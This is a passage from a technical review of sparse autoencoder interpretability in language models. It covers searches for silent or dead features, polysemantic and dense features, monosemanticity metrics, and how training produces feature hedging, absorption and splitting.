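These searches often get stuck. Cardoso and colleagues tested them on 486 features from SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, using the strongest dataset example for each feature as a reference. When they ran GCG several times from the same starting prompt, the results typically differed by 20% of the reference value. Starting from model-written text gave better results than starting from random tokens in 62% of comparisons. GCG's estimates of how much each token replacement would help were also noisy, and many good replacements had poor estimates.

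ADAPT builds several groups of starting prompts from tokens to which the model assigns high probability, and keeps the groups separate so that one early success doesn't displace the others. It activated the target feature more strongly than GCG in 70% of cases. One run takes about 80 seconds on a single graphics processor, so running it on the roughly 1,726 features that Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested would take about 38 hours.

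*Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) replaces the separate search for each feature with a trained model. This model is a copy of Qwen3.6-27B, an open language model, trained to take a direction as input and generate text whose activations in the original model point that way. For an SAE feature, the direction is its encoder weights wᵢ. The training reward is the cosine similarity between the direction and the best-matching activation in the text, so it provides a useful signal even when the feature doesn't fire.

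The writer was tested on 512 of the roughly 131,000 features in an SAE. The best of eight texts made the feature fire in 89% of cases, and in 31% it produced a higher pre-activation than anything in a corpus of 10 million tokens. The texts were also readable. For one feature that fires on forms of "perpetuate", the writer produced sentences about faults that perpetuate earthquakes, while the top examples in the corpus were about perpetuating conflicts and stereotypes.

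Texts written to activate a feature may cover only part of what it responds to. When another language model wrote labels from the writer's texts, the labels correctly identified 38% of the held-out passages on which the features fire, compared with 71% for labels based on corpus passages. The labels from the writer's texts were too narrow because the texts for a given feature tended to resemble one another. For a silent feature, researchers have only such texts, so its first label is likely to be too narrow as well.

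### Why a failed search does not prove death

All 512 features that De Schamphelaere and colleagues tested fire on some ordinary text, so none of them is dead. But 33 of them (6.5%) didn't fire on any of the 64 texts that the writer produced for each feature. The team divided the features into four equal groups by how often they fire, and 31 of the 33 were in the group that fires least often, where they made up 24% of the features.

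The writer failed on 29% of features that relate to lists and tables, but on only 0.1% of features for topics. A language model that had seen corpus passages on which the missed features fire could write new texts that activated them. De Schamphelaere and colleagues suggest that the writer failed because the direction alone doesn't specify enough of the context a feature needs. For example, a feature that fires in the fourth row of a table needs three rows before it, which a list of related words won't provide.

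Gur-Arieh and colleagues' prompts have a similar weakness, and the researchers acknowledge that token-based methods may struggle with features that depend on position. Their starting guess can also be wrong. They compared what activates a feature with what it promotes for 100 ordinary features. The two had no clear relation in 13% of cases and described different aspects of the feature in another 23%. In one example, a feature fires on sentences about business competition and promotes words about war, as in "trade war" or "bidding war". If that feature had been silent, prompts full of words about soldiers and battles might never have activated it.

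A failed search is stronger evidence that a feature is dead if the search rarely fails on live features. Suppose, for illustration, that half of the features with a zero count are dead and half are silent. If the search fails on a share q of the silent ones, a feature has a 1 ÷ (1 + q) chance of being dead after a failed search. The values of q in the table come from tests by De Schamphelaere and colleagues, who also ran their writer on an SAE with about 2 million features.

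| Features tested | Texts per feature | Share that never fired (q) | Chance that a feature is dead after a failed search |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE with 131,000 features, all 512 | 64 | 6.5% | 94% |
| Same SAE, rarest quarter | 64 | 24% | 81% |
| SAE with 2 million features, rarest quarter | 8 | 82% | 55% |

In the last row, the failed search hardly changes the initial 50%. Almost all the features in that row had fired at least 20 times in 16 million tokens. Silent features fire less often than that on ordinary text, so a search may fail on even more of them. No published test gives the failure rate for silent features, because testing a search requires features that are known to fire.

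The result also depends on the initial guess of one half, which is far too low for some SAEs. Chaudhry and colleagues argue that poor data diversity does not fully explain why some features never fire. In one experiment, they generated artificial activations from 1,024 known directions, combining 16 at a time. No direction was rare, so missing text can't explain why TopK SAEs still lost more than 95% of their features when the directions were very similar to one another.

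If 95% of the features with zero counts in an SAE are dead, a failed search as weak as the one in the last row raises the probability that the searched feature is dead only to 96%. A stronger search would raise it further, but only a proof from the weights could raise it to 100%.

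## Features that fire on unrelated concepts

Researchers can collect plenty of examples from a feature that fires often, but they still have to judge whether the examples belong to unrelated concepts. They have used human readers, language models, labelled datasets and image models to do this, and these methods sometimes give different results.

### What "unrelated" means

One strict rule is to treat a feature's firings as one concept only if a single description covers them without listing separate cases, excludes similar inputs on which the feature stays off, and correctly predicts further firings. The rule excludes lists because almost any set of inputs fits a description that joins cases with "or". For example, Bricken and colleagues' mixed neuron fits "citations or dialogue or HTTP requests or Korean text", which is not a single concept.

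A broad feature isn't polysemantic if a single description covers the inputs it fires on and correctly predicts others. Suppose a feature fires on Korean, Finnish and Arabic text. The description "text in a language other than English" covers all three and predicts that the feature will also fire on Swahili. If it does, the feature is monosemantic and broad. If it stays off on Swahili and every other language, the description is wrong and the feature has three separate triggers.

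Features that fire on a word with several senses are harder to judge. In *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words*, Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025) call such words polysemous and reserve "polysemantic" for parts of a network that respond to several things. Barez and colleagues' feature for both senses of "bank" may just track the word itself, which is a single concept if words count as concepts. Synonyms can help to decide, because a feature that mixes the two meanings should fire on both "lender" and "riverside", while one that tracks the word should fire on neither.

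People can disagree about how many senses a word has. In the dataset that Minegishi and colleagues use, "space" has one meaning in sentences about an open space in the jungle and the space between someone's teeth, and a different one in a sentence about astronauts. Another reader might count three meanings.

### Dense features

A feature that fires on a third of all tokens will look polysemantic in almost any sample, because its examples come from every kind of text. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues call a feature dense if it fires on more than 10% of tokens (*Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, 2025). They argue that many dense features reflect something the language model uses and are not just by-products of SAE training.

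The main test in "Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs" looked at dense features, which fire on a large share of tokens, using activations from layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B. The researchers removed the directions spanned by an SAE's dense features from the activations and trained a new SAE on the rest. The new SAE had far fewer dense features. When they instead removed the directions of an equal number of non-dense features, dense features appeared again. Dense features therefore come from something in the activations, although this doesn't show that each one stands for a single concept.

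Many dense features also come in pairs with nearly opposite weights. Feature values can't be negative, so an SAE needs two features to represent a quantity that can go either way. Sun and colleagues measure this with a score for each feature i:

sᵢ = the largest value of cos(wᵢ, wⱼ) × cos(vᵢ, vⱼ) over all other features j

Here cos is the cosine similarity. If two features have opposite encoder weights and opposite decoder directions, both similarities are −1 and the score is 1. Two near-copies of one feature would also score close to 1, but Sun and colleagues found none. Most features that fire on more than 30% of tokens scored above 0.9. Someone who reads the examples of only one feature in a pair sees half of the quantity the pair represents.

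Sun and colleagues sorted some of the dense features into six kinds:

| Kind | What the features track | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Distance from the start of the sentence, paragraph or input | Rank correlation with that distance above 0.4 in size |
| Context-binding | The main topic of the current passage, whatever it is | Amplifying the feature moves the model's text towards that topic |
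| Nullspace | For some of them, how uncertain the model is about the next token | Removing the direction changes that uncertainty |
| Alphabet | The first letter of the next token | At least 90 of the 100 tokens the feature most promotes, or most suppresses, share a first letter |
| Meaningful-word | Nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs, as opposed to words like "the" | This grouping predicts firing with an AUC of about 0.8 for many features (0.5 is chance) |
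| Principal-component | The direction in which activations vary most | Cosine similarity above 0.75 with that direction, but no clear meaning |

The alphabet features show that reading a feature's inputs is sometimes not enough to tell what it does. One of them fires on 16% of tokens, and 98 of the 100 tokens it promotes most start with R. The passages before words starting with R share no subject, so the feature's inputs look unrelated even though its effect is simple.

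Context-binding features are harder to fit into the definition. One pair in layer 12 seemed to separate facts about a casino from a search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another. Sun and colleagues amplified each feature while the model continued a text, then had a language model judge which feature's examples the continuation resembled. For this pair, the judge was undecided in 4% of cases when the examples came from the same text and in 71% when they came from other texts. The features therefore seem to have a definite meaning within each text, but that meaning changes from one text to another. They are polysemantic when sorted by topic, but might still be monosemantic if "the topic currently under discussion" counts as a concept. Sun and colleagues can't rule out that the features represent some general property that is hard to put into words.

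The six kinds cover fewer than half of the dense features. Sun and colleagues suspect that some of the others are noisy mixtures of rarer features, which would make them polysemantic. A high firing rate is therefore a reason to examine what a feature does, but it does not show whether the feature is polysemantic.

### The trade-war feature

By definition, whether a feature is polysemantic depends only on the inputs on which it fires. If a researcher also looks at what the feature promotes, a monosemantic feature can appear to combine two unrelated concepts. For example, Gur-Arieh and colleagues found a feature that fires on business competition and promotes words about war.

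The "business competition" feature appears to make the model more likely to describe competition as war, as in "trade war". This would connect its inputs to its effect on the output, which otherwise look unrelated. Its inputs still fit one description, so it isn't polysemantic. Gur-Arieh and colleagues also mention "culture war", which suggests testing whether the feature fires on social disputes too. If it does, "business competition" is too narrow a label, and something like "rivalry that people describe as war" would be better.

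In a comparison of the input and output labels of 100 features, the two labels were similar in 41% of cases, and in 23% the output label was a more general version of the input label. In another 23%, the labels described different aspects but made sense together, such as political events on the input side and days, weeks and months on the output side. The labels of the remaining 13% had no clear relation. One of these features had an input label about notable locations, organizations or events and an output label about self-reflection and purpose.

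The 13% is not an estimate of how many features are polysemantic, because a feature can fire on one concept and promote an unrelated one, and a feature with two matching labels can have triggers that neither label covers. The comparison also included only features whose labels had passed an input test and an output test, which probably excluded many of the most confusing features. The input test was lenient, since it required only that five sentences written to fit the label activate the feature more, on average, than five that were not. One label that passed was "locations, organizations or events", so that feature might have several triggers.

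### Strong firings and ordinary firings

Anthropic's "Golden Gate Bridge" feature, from a 2024 SAE for its language model Claude 3 Sonnet, was named for the examples on which it fires most strongly. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a forum post, accepts that the feature's strongest firings are about the bridge but objects that most of its firings are not. Judging by eye from Anthropic's graph, the post estimates that the label fits only very strong firings, which make up less than 10% of the total. It also points out that Anthropic's automated ratings classed the text at a typical firing as "irrelevant".

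The 10% is a rough estimate, but Bricken and colleagues' Arabic-script feature also matched its label much less often when it fired weakly.

This decline matters for some uses of a feature. The post gives the example of shutting down an AI system when a "code error" feature fires too much. Weak firings on correct code would cause false alarms, but a threshold high enough to prevent them would miss some real errors.

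A reply to the post argues that strong firings should count for more, because removing them damages the model's predictions more than removing weak ones. It proposes this measure:

weighted share = (sum of the feature's values on text about the bridge) ÷ (sum of all its values)

Suppose a feature fires 100 times with a value of 10, always on text about the bridge, and 900 times with a value of 1, always on other text. The label fits 10% of the firings. If each firing is weighted by its value, the label fits 1,000 ÷ 1,900, or 53%. If the decoder direction has length one, the squared length of the feature's contribution to the reconstruction equals its value squared. If firings are weighted by this squared length, the label fits 10,000 ÷ 10,900, or 92%.

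The 10% figure matters for an alarm that goes off whenever the feature fires, while the 92% figure is more relevant to a study of what the feature contributes to the reconstruction. According to the same reply, weak firings do have some effect on the model's predictions, so a label that covers only the strong ones is incomplete.

Gao and colleagues looked at random firings of their features instead of the strongest ones, and still found many features with patterns they could quickly recognise. Random firings show what a feature usually responds to, but they can miss a rare trigger. If a second trigger causes 2% of a feature's firings, 20 random firings have a 67% chance of missing it. The strongest firings can miss even a common trigger. If one trigger regularly produces values near 10 and another causes 40% of the firings but never produces values above 3, the 20 strongest firings will all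 come from the first trigger.

### One neuron with three meanings

The choice of corpus can mislead researchers too. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) searched about 625,000 sentences from four datasets for those that produced the highest values in individual neurons in the last layer of BERT, a 2018 language model from Google.

The sentences that most strongly activated neuron 221 in a set of Quora questions were about the meanings of songs. In a question-answering dataset made from Wikipedia, they described historical events and began with dates. In a collection of novels, they described characters taking documents, business cards or walkie-talkies out of bags and pockets. Someone who had seen only one of these datasets could have given the neuron a clear but wrong label.

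To find out how often neurons had different patterns in different datasets, pairs of readers looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences. Both readers found a pattern in 80% of the sets for neurons, compared with 14% of sets chosen at random. On average, each neuron had 2.5 different patterns across the datasets. That average covers at most 12 neurons, because the readers saw only 25 sets for neurons and each comparison between datasets needed at least two.

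The readers also found patterns in 82% of the sets for random directions, which are arbitrary mixtures of neurons. A pattern in the top ten sentences is therefore weak evidence that a direction has any special meaning.

Bolukbasi and colleagues give three reasons for the illusion:

- The datasets occupy different regions of BERT's activation space, so the top sentences in each dataset come from different places.
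- Sentences that are close together in that space tend to have similar content, so the top ten often share a subject even if the neuron doesn't track it.
- Readers sometimes see patterns that aren't there. One reader reported 1.6 patterns per set and another only 0.56.

They also tested whether any meanings held across datasets. For each neuron, they divided a dataset's sentences into five groups by the neuron's value, then checked whether the frequency of a given token rose or fell steadily across the groups. Within a single dataset, 23–30% of neuron-token pairs showed a steady trend, compared with about 1.7% expected by chance. Only 1.9% of pairs showed one in all four datasets. So some neurons are consistently related to particular tokens, but most relations that appear in one dataset disappear in another.

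These figures don't apply to SAEs. A BERT neuron has some value on every sentence, so even a neuron with no clear meaning has ten top-activating sentences, whereas SAE features are off on most inputs. But an SAE feature can mislead in a similar way. For example, a feature that fires on both senses of "bank" would appear to fire on only one if it were tested on a corpus of financial news.

### What to sample instead

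A better sample includes examples from every level of firing. A researcher can divide the range from zero to the feature's highest value into bands and read random examples from each. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* suggests also reporting each band's share of the firings, since a band near the top may hold only a tiny fraction of them. A small sample can miss other kinds of firing. If 30 random examples from one band all fit the label, up to about 10% of that band's firings could still be of another kind.

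Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend repeating the test on several datasets. For a language model, these could include code, other languages, fiction and technical documents. Adding more text of the same kind helps find rare triggers, but not triggers that never appear in that kind of text.

A feature's firings can show that its label is too narrow, but not that it is too broad. To test that, a researcher needs inputs on which the label predicts a firing. The post suggests finding every occurrence of the exact phrase "Golden Gate Bridge" in a corpus and plotting the feature's value at each one. If the feature often stays off, the label is missing some condition. For example, the feature might fire only in travel writing. Similar inputs that don't fit the label are also useful, such as text about other suspension bridges or other sights in San Francisco.

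### Overlap between labelled concepts

Reading examples takes too long for thousands of features, so several teams have proposed automatic measures. Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, use datasets in which every word or text already has a label, such as its part of speech or the subject of a news story. For each label, they list the 80 units with the highest average value, where a unit is either a neuron (one entry of the model's activation) or an SAE feature. They then calculate:

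overlap = (number of units on every list) ÷ (number of units on at least one list)

For four parts of speech in Gemma 2 2B, the overlap was about 38% for the model's own neurons and 18% for an SAE with about 16,000 features. An overlap of 18% still means that between 18 and 37 of the top 80 features for each part of speech are shared by all four. A larger SAE with about 65,000 features had less overlap on every dataset. This was also true when the comparison included every feature that fired, instead of only the top 80.

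Overlap between feature lists does not reliably show whether the concepts are unrelated. One of Sun and colleagues' meaningful-word features could track a single distinction and still be on the lists for nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs. Overlap also misses concepts that have no label. A feature that fires on verbs and on HTTP requests would be on only one list if the dataset contained no HTTP requests.

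Fereidouni and colleagues object to overlap for a different reason, which is that it ignores how strongly a feature fires on each concept. Their alternative, a separability score, compares the distributions of a feature's values. Let pᵢ be the distribution on inputs with concept i, let m be the average of these distributions over k concepts, and let H be the entropy, which measures how spread out a distribution is. The score for one feature is

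D = √(J / log₂ k), where J = H(m) − (H(p₁) + … + H(pₖ)) / k

D is 0 if the feature has the same distribution for every concept and 1 if the distributions don't overlap. The table gives the average over all units for Gemma 2 2B.

| Dataset | Model's own neurons | SAE, 16,000 features | SAE, 65,000 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 0.343 | 0.539 | 0.600 |
| Named entities | 0.308 | 0.581 | 0.621 |
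| News subjects | 0.366 | 0.650 | 0.709 |
| Emotions | 0.322 | 0.431 | 0.446 |
| Encyclopedia categories | 0.405 | 0.621 | 0.680 |

A high score doesn't rule out polysemantic features in the sense used here. If a feature always has a value near 1 on sports news and near 5 on business news, D is 1 even though the feature fires on both. Fereidouni and colleagues argue that such a feature may still count as monosemantic, since its value can be used to tell the concepts apart. That is reasonable only for someone who reads the exact value rather than just whether the feature fired.

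The score also favours features that rarely fire. Fereidouni and colleagues set D to 1 whenever all of a feature's firings belong to one concept, so a feature that fires on a single sentence gets a perfect score. Larger SAEs tend to have lower firing rates, which may explain part of their advantage in the table.

The score has some practical value because it predicted, across models and SAEs, how well the team could suppress one concept without harming others. The correlation was 0.77 for methods that only partly suppress a unit's value. But the calculation pooled SAEs with the models' own neurons, so the correlation may largely reflect the difference between those two groups.

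### Similarity between the inputs

Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, avoid labels altogether. They work with SAEs for CLIP, a model that relates images to text, and use a separate image model to judge how similar two images are. For each feature, they scale its values so that they run from 0 to 1. If aₙ is the scaled value on image n and sₙₘ is the similarity between images n and m, the monosemanticity score is the weighted average

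MS = (sum of aₙaₘsₙₘ) ÷ (sum of aₙaₘ)

over all pairs of different images. (The paper's formula divides by the number of pairs instead, but that would give a score near zero to any feature that fires on few images, and the paper reports scores as high as 1.00.)

Suppose a feature has a scaled value of 1 on two photos of parrots and 0.5 on a photo of a ruler. The parrot photos have a similarity of 0.8 to each other and 0 to the ruler. The score is 0.8 ÷ (1 + 0.5 + 0.5) = 0.4. If the feature's value on the ruler were 0.1, the score would rise to 0.8 ÷ 1.2, or about 0.67.

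Pach and colleagues checked the score against human judgement by showing people the 16 top images for each of two units and asking which set looked more similar and focused on the same thing. The majority chose the set from the higher-scoring unit in 79% of 1,000 comparisons. Agreement was 56% when the two scores were nearly equal and over 90% when they were far apart. This supports the score as a measure of how alike the top images are, but the participants never saw images that activated the units more weakly.

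The best features make an SAE look better than its average feature does. In the last layer of CLIP, a BatchTopK SAE with 3,072 features had a best score of 0.78 and an average of 0.19. With 49,152 features, the best score rose to 1.00 while the average fell to 0.13. Both averages were well above the 0.01 average for the model's own neurons. The scores also depend on the image model used for scoring. With a different one, the neurons averaged 0.48 and the smaller SAE 0.61.

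The score can't distinguish polysemantic features from broad ones. If a feature fires equally on many images of parrots and many images of rulers, with a similarity of 0.8 within each group and 0 between them, its score is about 0.4, because about half of all pairs are within a group. A broad feature whose images all have a similarity of 0.4 to one another gets the same score. Grouping the images first would reveal the difference. The method also needs changes to work on text, because a word's meaning often depends on the words around it.

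### Tests with polysemous words

Minegishi and colleagues built their test, PS-Eval, from 1,112 pairs of sentences that share a word. In half of the pairs the word has the same meaning in both sentences, and in the other half it has different meanings. For each sentence, the test finds the feature with the highest value at that word, then checks whether it is the same feature in both:

| | Same meaning | Different meanings |
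|---|---|---|
| Same top feature | true positive (TP) | false positive (FP) |
| Different top features | false negative (FN) | true negative (TN) |

Two of the resulting measures are

specificity = TN ÷ (TN + FP)

F1 = 2TP ÷ (2TP + FP + FN)

ReLU SAEs for GPT-2 small had the highest F1 scores, followed by JumpReLU and then TopK. Minegishi and colleagues conclude that sparsity steps designed to improve reconstruction at a given L0 don't necessarily produce more monosemantic features.

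Both F1 and specificity can be misleading. An SAE that always had the same top feature for a word, whatever its meaning, would get an F1 of 0.67 and a specificity of 0. Specificity would be 1 if the top feature were never the same twice, even though such features would be useless for recognising a meaning. Specificity also rose in deeper layers, where the language model has had more processing steps to use the context, so a low value in an early layer may mean that the model itself hasn't yet separated the senses.

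The test uses only the top feature, so it can also penalise an SAE for having a good feature for the word itself. If a feature for "space" is strongest in both sentences, the pair counts as a false positive even if weaker features distinguish astronauts from teeth. The test covers only meanings that share a word, so it could miss a feature that mixes academic citations with Korean text.

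## How training produces mixed features

A feature can end up with two meanings because mixing them lowers the training loss. This happens when an SAE has fewer features than its data has concepts, or when it has enough features but too few are allowed to fire on each token.

### One feature for two concepts

Suppose a language model represents two concepts as perpendicular directions a and b, each of length one. Concept b occurs in half of the cases where a occurs and never without a, so half of the relevant activations equal a and the other half equal a + b. The SAE has no biases or sparsity penalty, and it has one feature to cover both concepts.

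Let the feature's decoder direction v have length one and lean at an angle θ from a towards b, so that v = cos θ a + sin θ b. The feature value that best reconstructs an activation x is v · x, which means that the best encoder weights also equal v. The squared error that remains is ‖x‖² − (v · x)². This gives:

- 1 − cos²θ when the activation is a
- 2 − (cos θ + sin θ)² = 1 − sin 2θ when the activation is a + b

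The average over both cases is

E(θ) = ¾ − ¼ cos 2θ − ½ sin 2θ

A feature that points exactly along a has θ = 0 and an average error of 0.5, because it misses b half of the time. The average error is lowest where its slope is zero, at tan 2θ = 2, or θ ≈ 32°, and equals ¾ − √5/4 there, or about 0.19. A feature at this angle reconstructs a alone less well (an error of 0.28 instead of 0), but its error on a + b falls from 1 to 0.11.

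If b is present in a fraction q of the cases where a is present, the same steps give tan 2θ = 2q / (1 − q). The best direction therefore leans towards b, however rarely the two occur together.

| Share of a's cases with b | Best lean towards b | Error if the feature points along a | Error at the best lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6° | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| 20% | 13° | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| 50% | 32° | 0.50 | 0.19 |
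| 90% | 43° | 0.90 | 0.05 |

In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) trained a one-feature SAE on artificial activations that match the 20% row. The feature's component along b was about a quarter of its component along a. The formula predicts 0.24, although their SAE also had biases and an L1 penalty.

### A second meaning that the training text hides

With no threshold, the feature in the 50% example also fires on b alone, where its pre-activation is sin 32°, or about 0.53. The training text never contained b alone, so this second meaning is visible only in a corpus that does.

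Suppose the only Portuguese text in the SAE's training corpus is recipes, and half of the recipes are in Portuguese. A feature for recipes would then respond partly to Portuguese. Every firing on the training corpus would fit the label "recipes", but the feature would also fire on a Portuguese court ruling.

A JumpReLU threshold of 0.7 would stop the feature from firing on b alone at its usual strength, since the pre-activation is 0.53 on b alone and 0.85 on a alone. But concepts vary in strength, and if b appeared alone at twice its usual strength, the pre-activation would be 1.05 and the feature would fire.

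*Broken Latents*, a post about SAEs trained on artificial data, describes features that mixed two concepts even though one of the two also occurred alone during training. The SAE had five features for 20 concepts, and one concept was present whenever either of two others was. The features for those two also partly represented the shared concept. Each fired strongly on its main concept and weakly when the shared concept appeared without it.

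Penalising weak firings (those below 70% of a feature's maximum) removed the mixing in this experiment. In a variant where the shared concept contributed more to the reconstruction error than any other concept, the same penalty left the SAE with no feature for the shared concept. The post also reports that the method had little success on real language models, possibly because strong and weak firings overlap too much to separate.

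### Feature hedging in narrow dictionaries

Chanin and colleagues call the mixing that results from too few features "feature hedging". They varied how two concepts occur together and trained a one-feature SAE on each version of the data:

| Relation between a and b | b's frequency when a is present | b's frequency when a is absent | What the feature learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 20% | 20% | a only |
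| b only with a | 20% | 0% | a plus some b |
| Positively correlated | 20% | 10% | a plus some b, unless the L1 penalty was strong |
| Negatively correlated | 10% | 20% | a minus some b |

The shared bias that the SAE adds to every reconstruction explains most of this pattern. When the feature is off, the optimal bias supplies the average amount of the second concept. When the feature fires, it only has to correct the difference from that amount. With independent concepts there is nothing to correct, and the bias did learn the second concept at a strength of 0.2, equal to its frequency. With negatively correlated concepts, the bias supplies too much of the second concept whenever concept a is present, so the feature subtracts some.

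A strong L1 penalty helps only when the concepts are positively correlated and concept b sometimes occurs alone. In that case, a feature with a positive b component also fires when b occurs alone, which increases the penalty. A negative component causes no extra firings. When Chanin and colleagues gave the SAE a second feature, it learned both correlated concepts correctly.

To look for hedging in language models, researchers added 64 new features to trained SAEs for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B and continued training. They also continued training an unextended copy of each SAE on the same text. If an old feature had mixed in a concept that now has its own feature, the old feature's decoder direction should lose that component. For each old feature, they took the difference between its decoder directions in the extended and unextended SAEs and measured how much of it lay in the space spanned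 by the 64 new directions. They then subtracted the same measurement for 64 random directions.

This "hedging degree" was highest in SAEs with 4,096 features or fewer and never reached zero, even with 65,536 features. But part of the decrease with size may come from the measure itself, because it averages over all the old features. If the new features draw components out of the same number of old ones in each SAE, the average is 512 times lower with 65,536 features than with 128. Random directions are also a lenient comparison, because trained features tend to lie where activations vary most, and ordinary changes during training probably move decoder directions there too.

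In one example, Chanin and colleagues added a feature to an SAE with 8,192 features, and the new feature came to fire on code that loads CSS style sheets into web pages. Among the old features, the one whose component along the new feature's direction shrank the most responded to "rel", an HTML attribute used mainly for linking style sheets. This old feature had apparently represented part of the narrower concept of loading CSS until that concept got its own feature.

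### When too few features may fire

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found similar mixing in SAEs with enough features but too low an L0. In their smallest experiment, five artificial concepts were each present 40% of the time, so on average two were present at once. An SAE with an L0 of 2 learned all five directions. The researchers then set L0 to 1.8 and started training from the correct solution.

Training moved the SAE away from that solution. When one concept was positively correlated with the other four, the features for those four each gained some of its direction. When the correlation was negative, they gained a negative component of that direction, and when there was no correlation, they did not change. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso expect negative components to be common in language models, since most subjects rarely occur together. They suggest that a feature for French poetry might contain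 a meaningless negative component of "Harry Potter".

In a larger experiment with 50 concepts, 11 were present on average. SAEs with an L0 of 11 learned every concept. At an L0 of 18, many features were still correct, but at an L0 of 5, every feature was mixed. The mixed dictionary had a mean squared error of 2.73 at this lower L0, compared with 4.88 for the correct one. Researchers usually compare SAEs by their reconstruction at a given L0, so here they would choose the mixed dictionary.

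The damage from a low L0 can also remain after L0 is raised. SAEs that began training at an L0 of 20 and gradually moved to 11 learned the correct features. Those that began at 2 and moved up to 11 still had many incorrect features at the end.

A proof in the same paper shows why the correct dictionary is unstable. Consider a token on which concepts i and j are present with strengths mᵢ and mⱼ, but only feature i may fire. Tilting feature i by a small amount ε towards concept j lowers the squared error on this token by about 2εmᵢmⱼ. On tokens where the tilt raises the error, the increase is proportional to ε², which is much smaller when ε is small. If tokens of the first kind exist, a small enough tilt therefore always lowers the loss.

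The proof assumes perpendicular concepts, an SAE without biases, and encoder weights equal to the decoder directions. Because both strengths are positive, it predicts a positive tilt for any two concepts that meet this condition, even if they are uncorrelated or negatively correlated. In the experiments, however, uncorrelated concepts did not mix, and negatively correlated ones produced negative components. The biases probably account for the difference, as they do in one-feature SAEs.

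### A test for the right L0

Nobody knows how many concepts a language model represents at each token, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose a test that uses only the decoder:

c = average of |cos(vᵢ, vⱼ)| over all pairs of features

If features for two perpendicular concepts each gain a component of 0.3 along the same third concept, their cosine similarity rises from 0 to 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. Widespread mixing should therefore raise c. Researchers train SAEs at many values of L0 and look for the one that gives the lowest c. In the experiment with 50 concepts, c was lowest at the correct L0 of 11.

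They then trained SAEs with 32,768 features on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. In both models, c rose sharply when L0 fell below about 200. SAEs with an L0 near 200 also did best on a benchmark of more than 100 classification tasks, where a simple classifier can use only a few SAE features. Most of the public SAEs they checked have an L0 below 100. If their estimate holds for other models and layers, many published features are mixtures.

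The test is better at ruling out a low L0 than at finding an exact value. In one layer of Gemma, c was nearly flat over a wide range of L0 above 200. At an L0 of 750, the researchers found signs that some features had become cleaner and others more mixed, so one L0 may not suit every feature. The right L0 also depends on dictionary size. For an SAE with 25 features trained on the 50 concepts, it was 7.6 instead of 11, and some hedging remained even at that L0.

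A high c can also occur without mixed features, because related concepts may have similar directions in the language model itself. Costa and Tolooshams (2026) argue in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* that the similarity between two directions means little unless we also know how often and how strongly their features fire together. Two features with a similarity of 0.8 don't interfere if they never fire on the same token, but they still raise c.

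### Feature absorption

Mixing can also leave gaps in what a feature detects. Suppose an SAE has a feature labelled "starts with S" and another for the word "short". Both should fire on "short", but in feature absorption only the "short" feature fires, and it also represents the first letter.

The sparsity penalty favors this arrangement. Let p be the direction for "starts with S" and c the direction for "short", where p and c are perpendicular unit vectors. The model's activation is p on "sun" and p + c on "short".

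| | Separate features | Absorption |
|---|---|---|
| Decoder direction of the "starts with S" feature | p | p |
| Decoder direction of the "short" feature | c | (p + c)/√2 |
| Features that fire on "sun" | "starts with S" | "starts with S" |
| Features that fire on "short" | both | "short" only |
| L1 penalty on "short", before multiplying by λ | 2 | 1.41 |
| Reconstruction error | 0 | 0 |

The "starts with S" feature can stay off on "short" if its encoder weights are p − c. Its pre-activation is then 1 on "sun" and 1 − 1 = 0 on "short".

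The "starts with S" feature is neither silent nor polysemantic, because it still fires on other words in the corpus and all its firings fit one concept. Only a test that includes words starting with S that don't activate it would reveal the gap. The "short" feature is also monosemantic, since it fires only on "short", but removing it would remove information about the first letter as well.

An SAE can produce absorption without any L1 penalty if L0 is too low. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso analyse two concepts, a and b, and two features, only one of which may fire at a time. They fix one feature along b and let the other lean from a towards b, and get the same error formula as before. But if b occurs only with a, the error is zero when one feature points along a and the other along a + b, because each activation then needs only one feature.

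*A is for Absorption* (2024) measured the absorption of first-letter features in Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Gemma 2. Absorption was more common in SAEs with more features and in those where fewer features fire at once. Hedging is more common in smaller SAEs, so making an SAE smaller to reduce absorption tends to increase hedging.

This trade-off affects Matryoshka SAEs, whose loss also requires nested groups of features (the first few hundred, the first few thousand, and so on) to each reconstruct the activation on their own. The small groups must learn general concepts without leaving gaps, which reduces absorption. But each group is in effect a narrow SAE, which causes hedging. Hedging adds some of the narrower concept to the general feature's encoder weights and absorption subtracts some, so Chanin and colleagues propose giving the smaller groups less weight in the loss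 to balance the two.

With one general concept and three narrower ones, a weight of 0.25 made the two effects nearly cancel. On Gemma 2 2B, giving each group about 0.75 times the weight of the next larger one produced the best results on several measures. Higher weights did better on one test of removing unwanted concepts, and the researchers could not explain why. They also found that a single weight can't always balance both effects for every concept.

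### How larger dictionaries split features

Absorption is a special case of feature splitting, in which a larger dictionary replaces one broad feature with several narrower ones. Suppose a model represents poodles as p + c₁ and terriers as p + c₂, where p stands for "dog" and p, c₁ and c₂ are perpendicular unit vectors. If both breeds are equally common and only one feature may fire per token, the best single feature for dogs leaves an average squared error of 0.5. Separate features for the two breeds reduce the error to zero. The SAE then has no general dog feature, although the model represents "dog".

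*A is for Absorption* detects splitting by training a classifier to recognise a word's first letter from a limited number of SAE features. If a second feature improves the classifier's F1 score by more than a set threshold, the letter's feature has probably split. For one SAE, the score for L jumped when the classifier could use two features, while the score for N hardly changed. This could happen if one feature fired on capital L and another on lower-case l. Splitting was more common in SAEs where fewer features fired.

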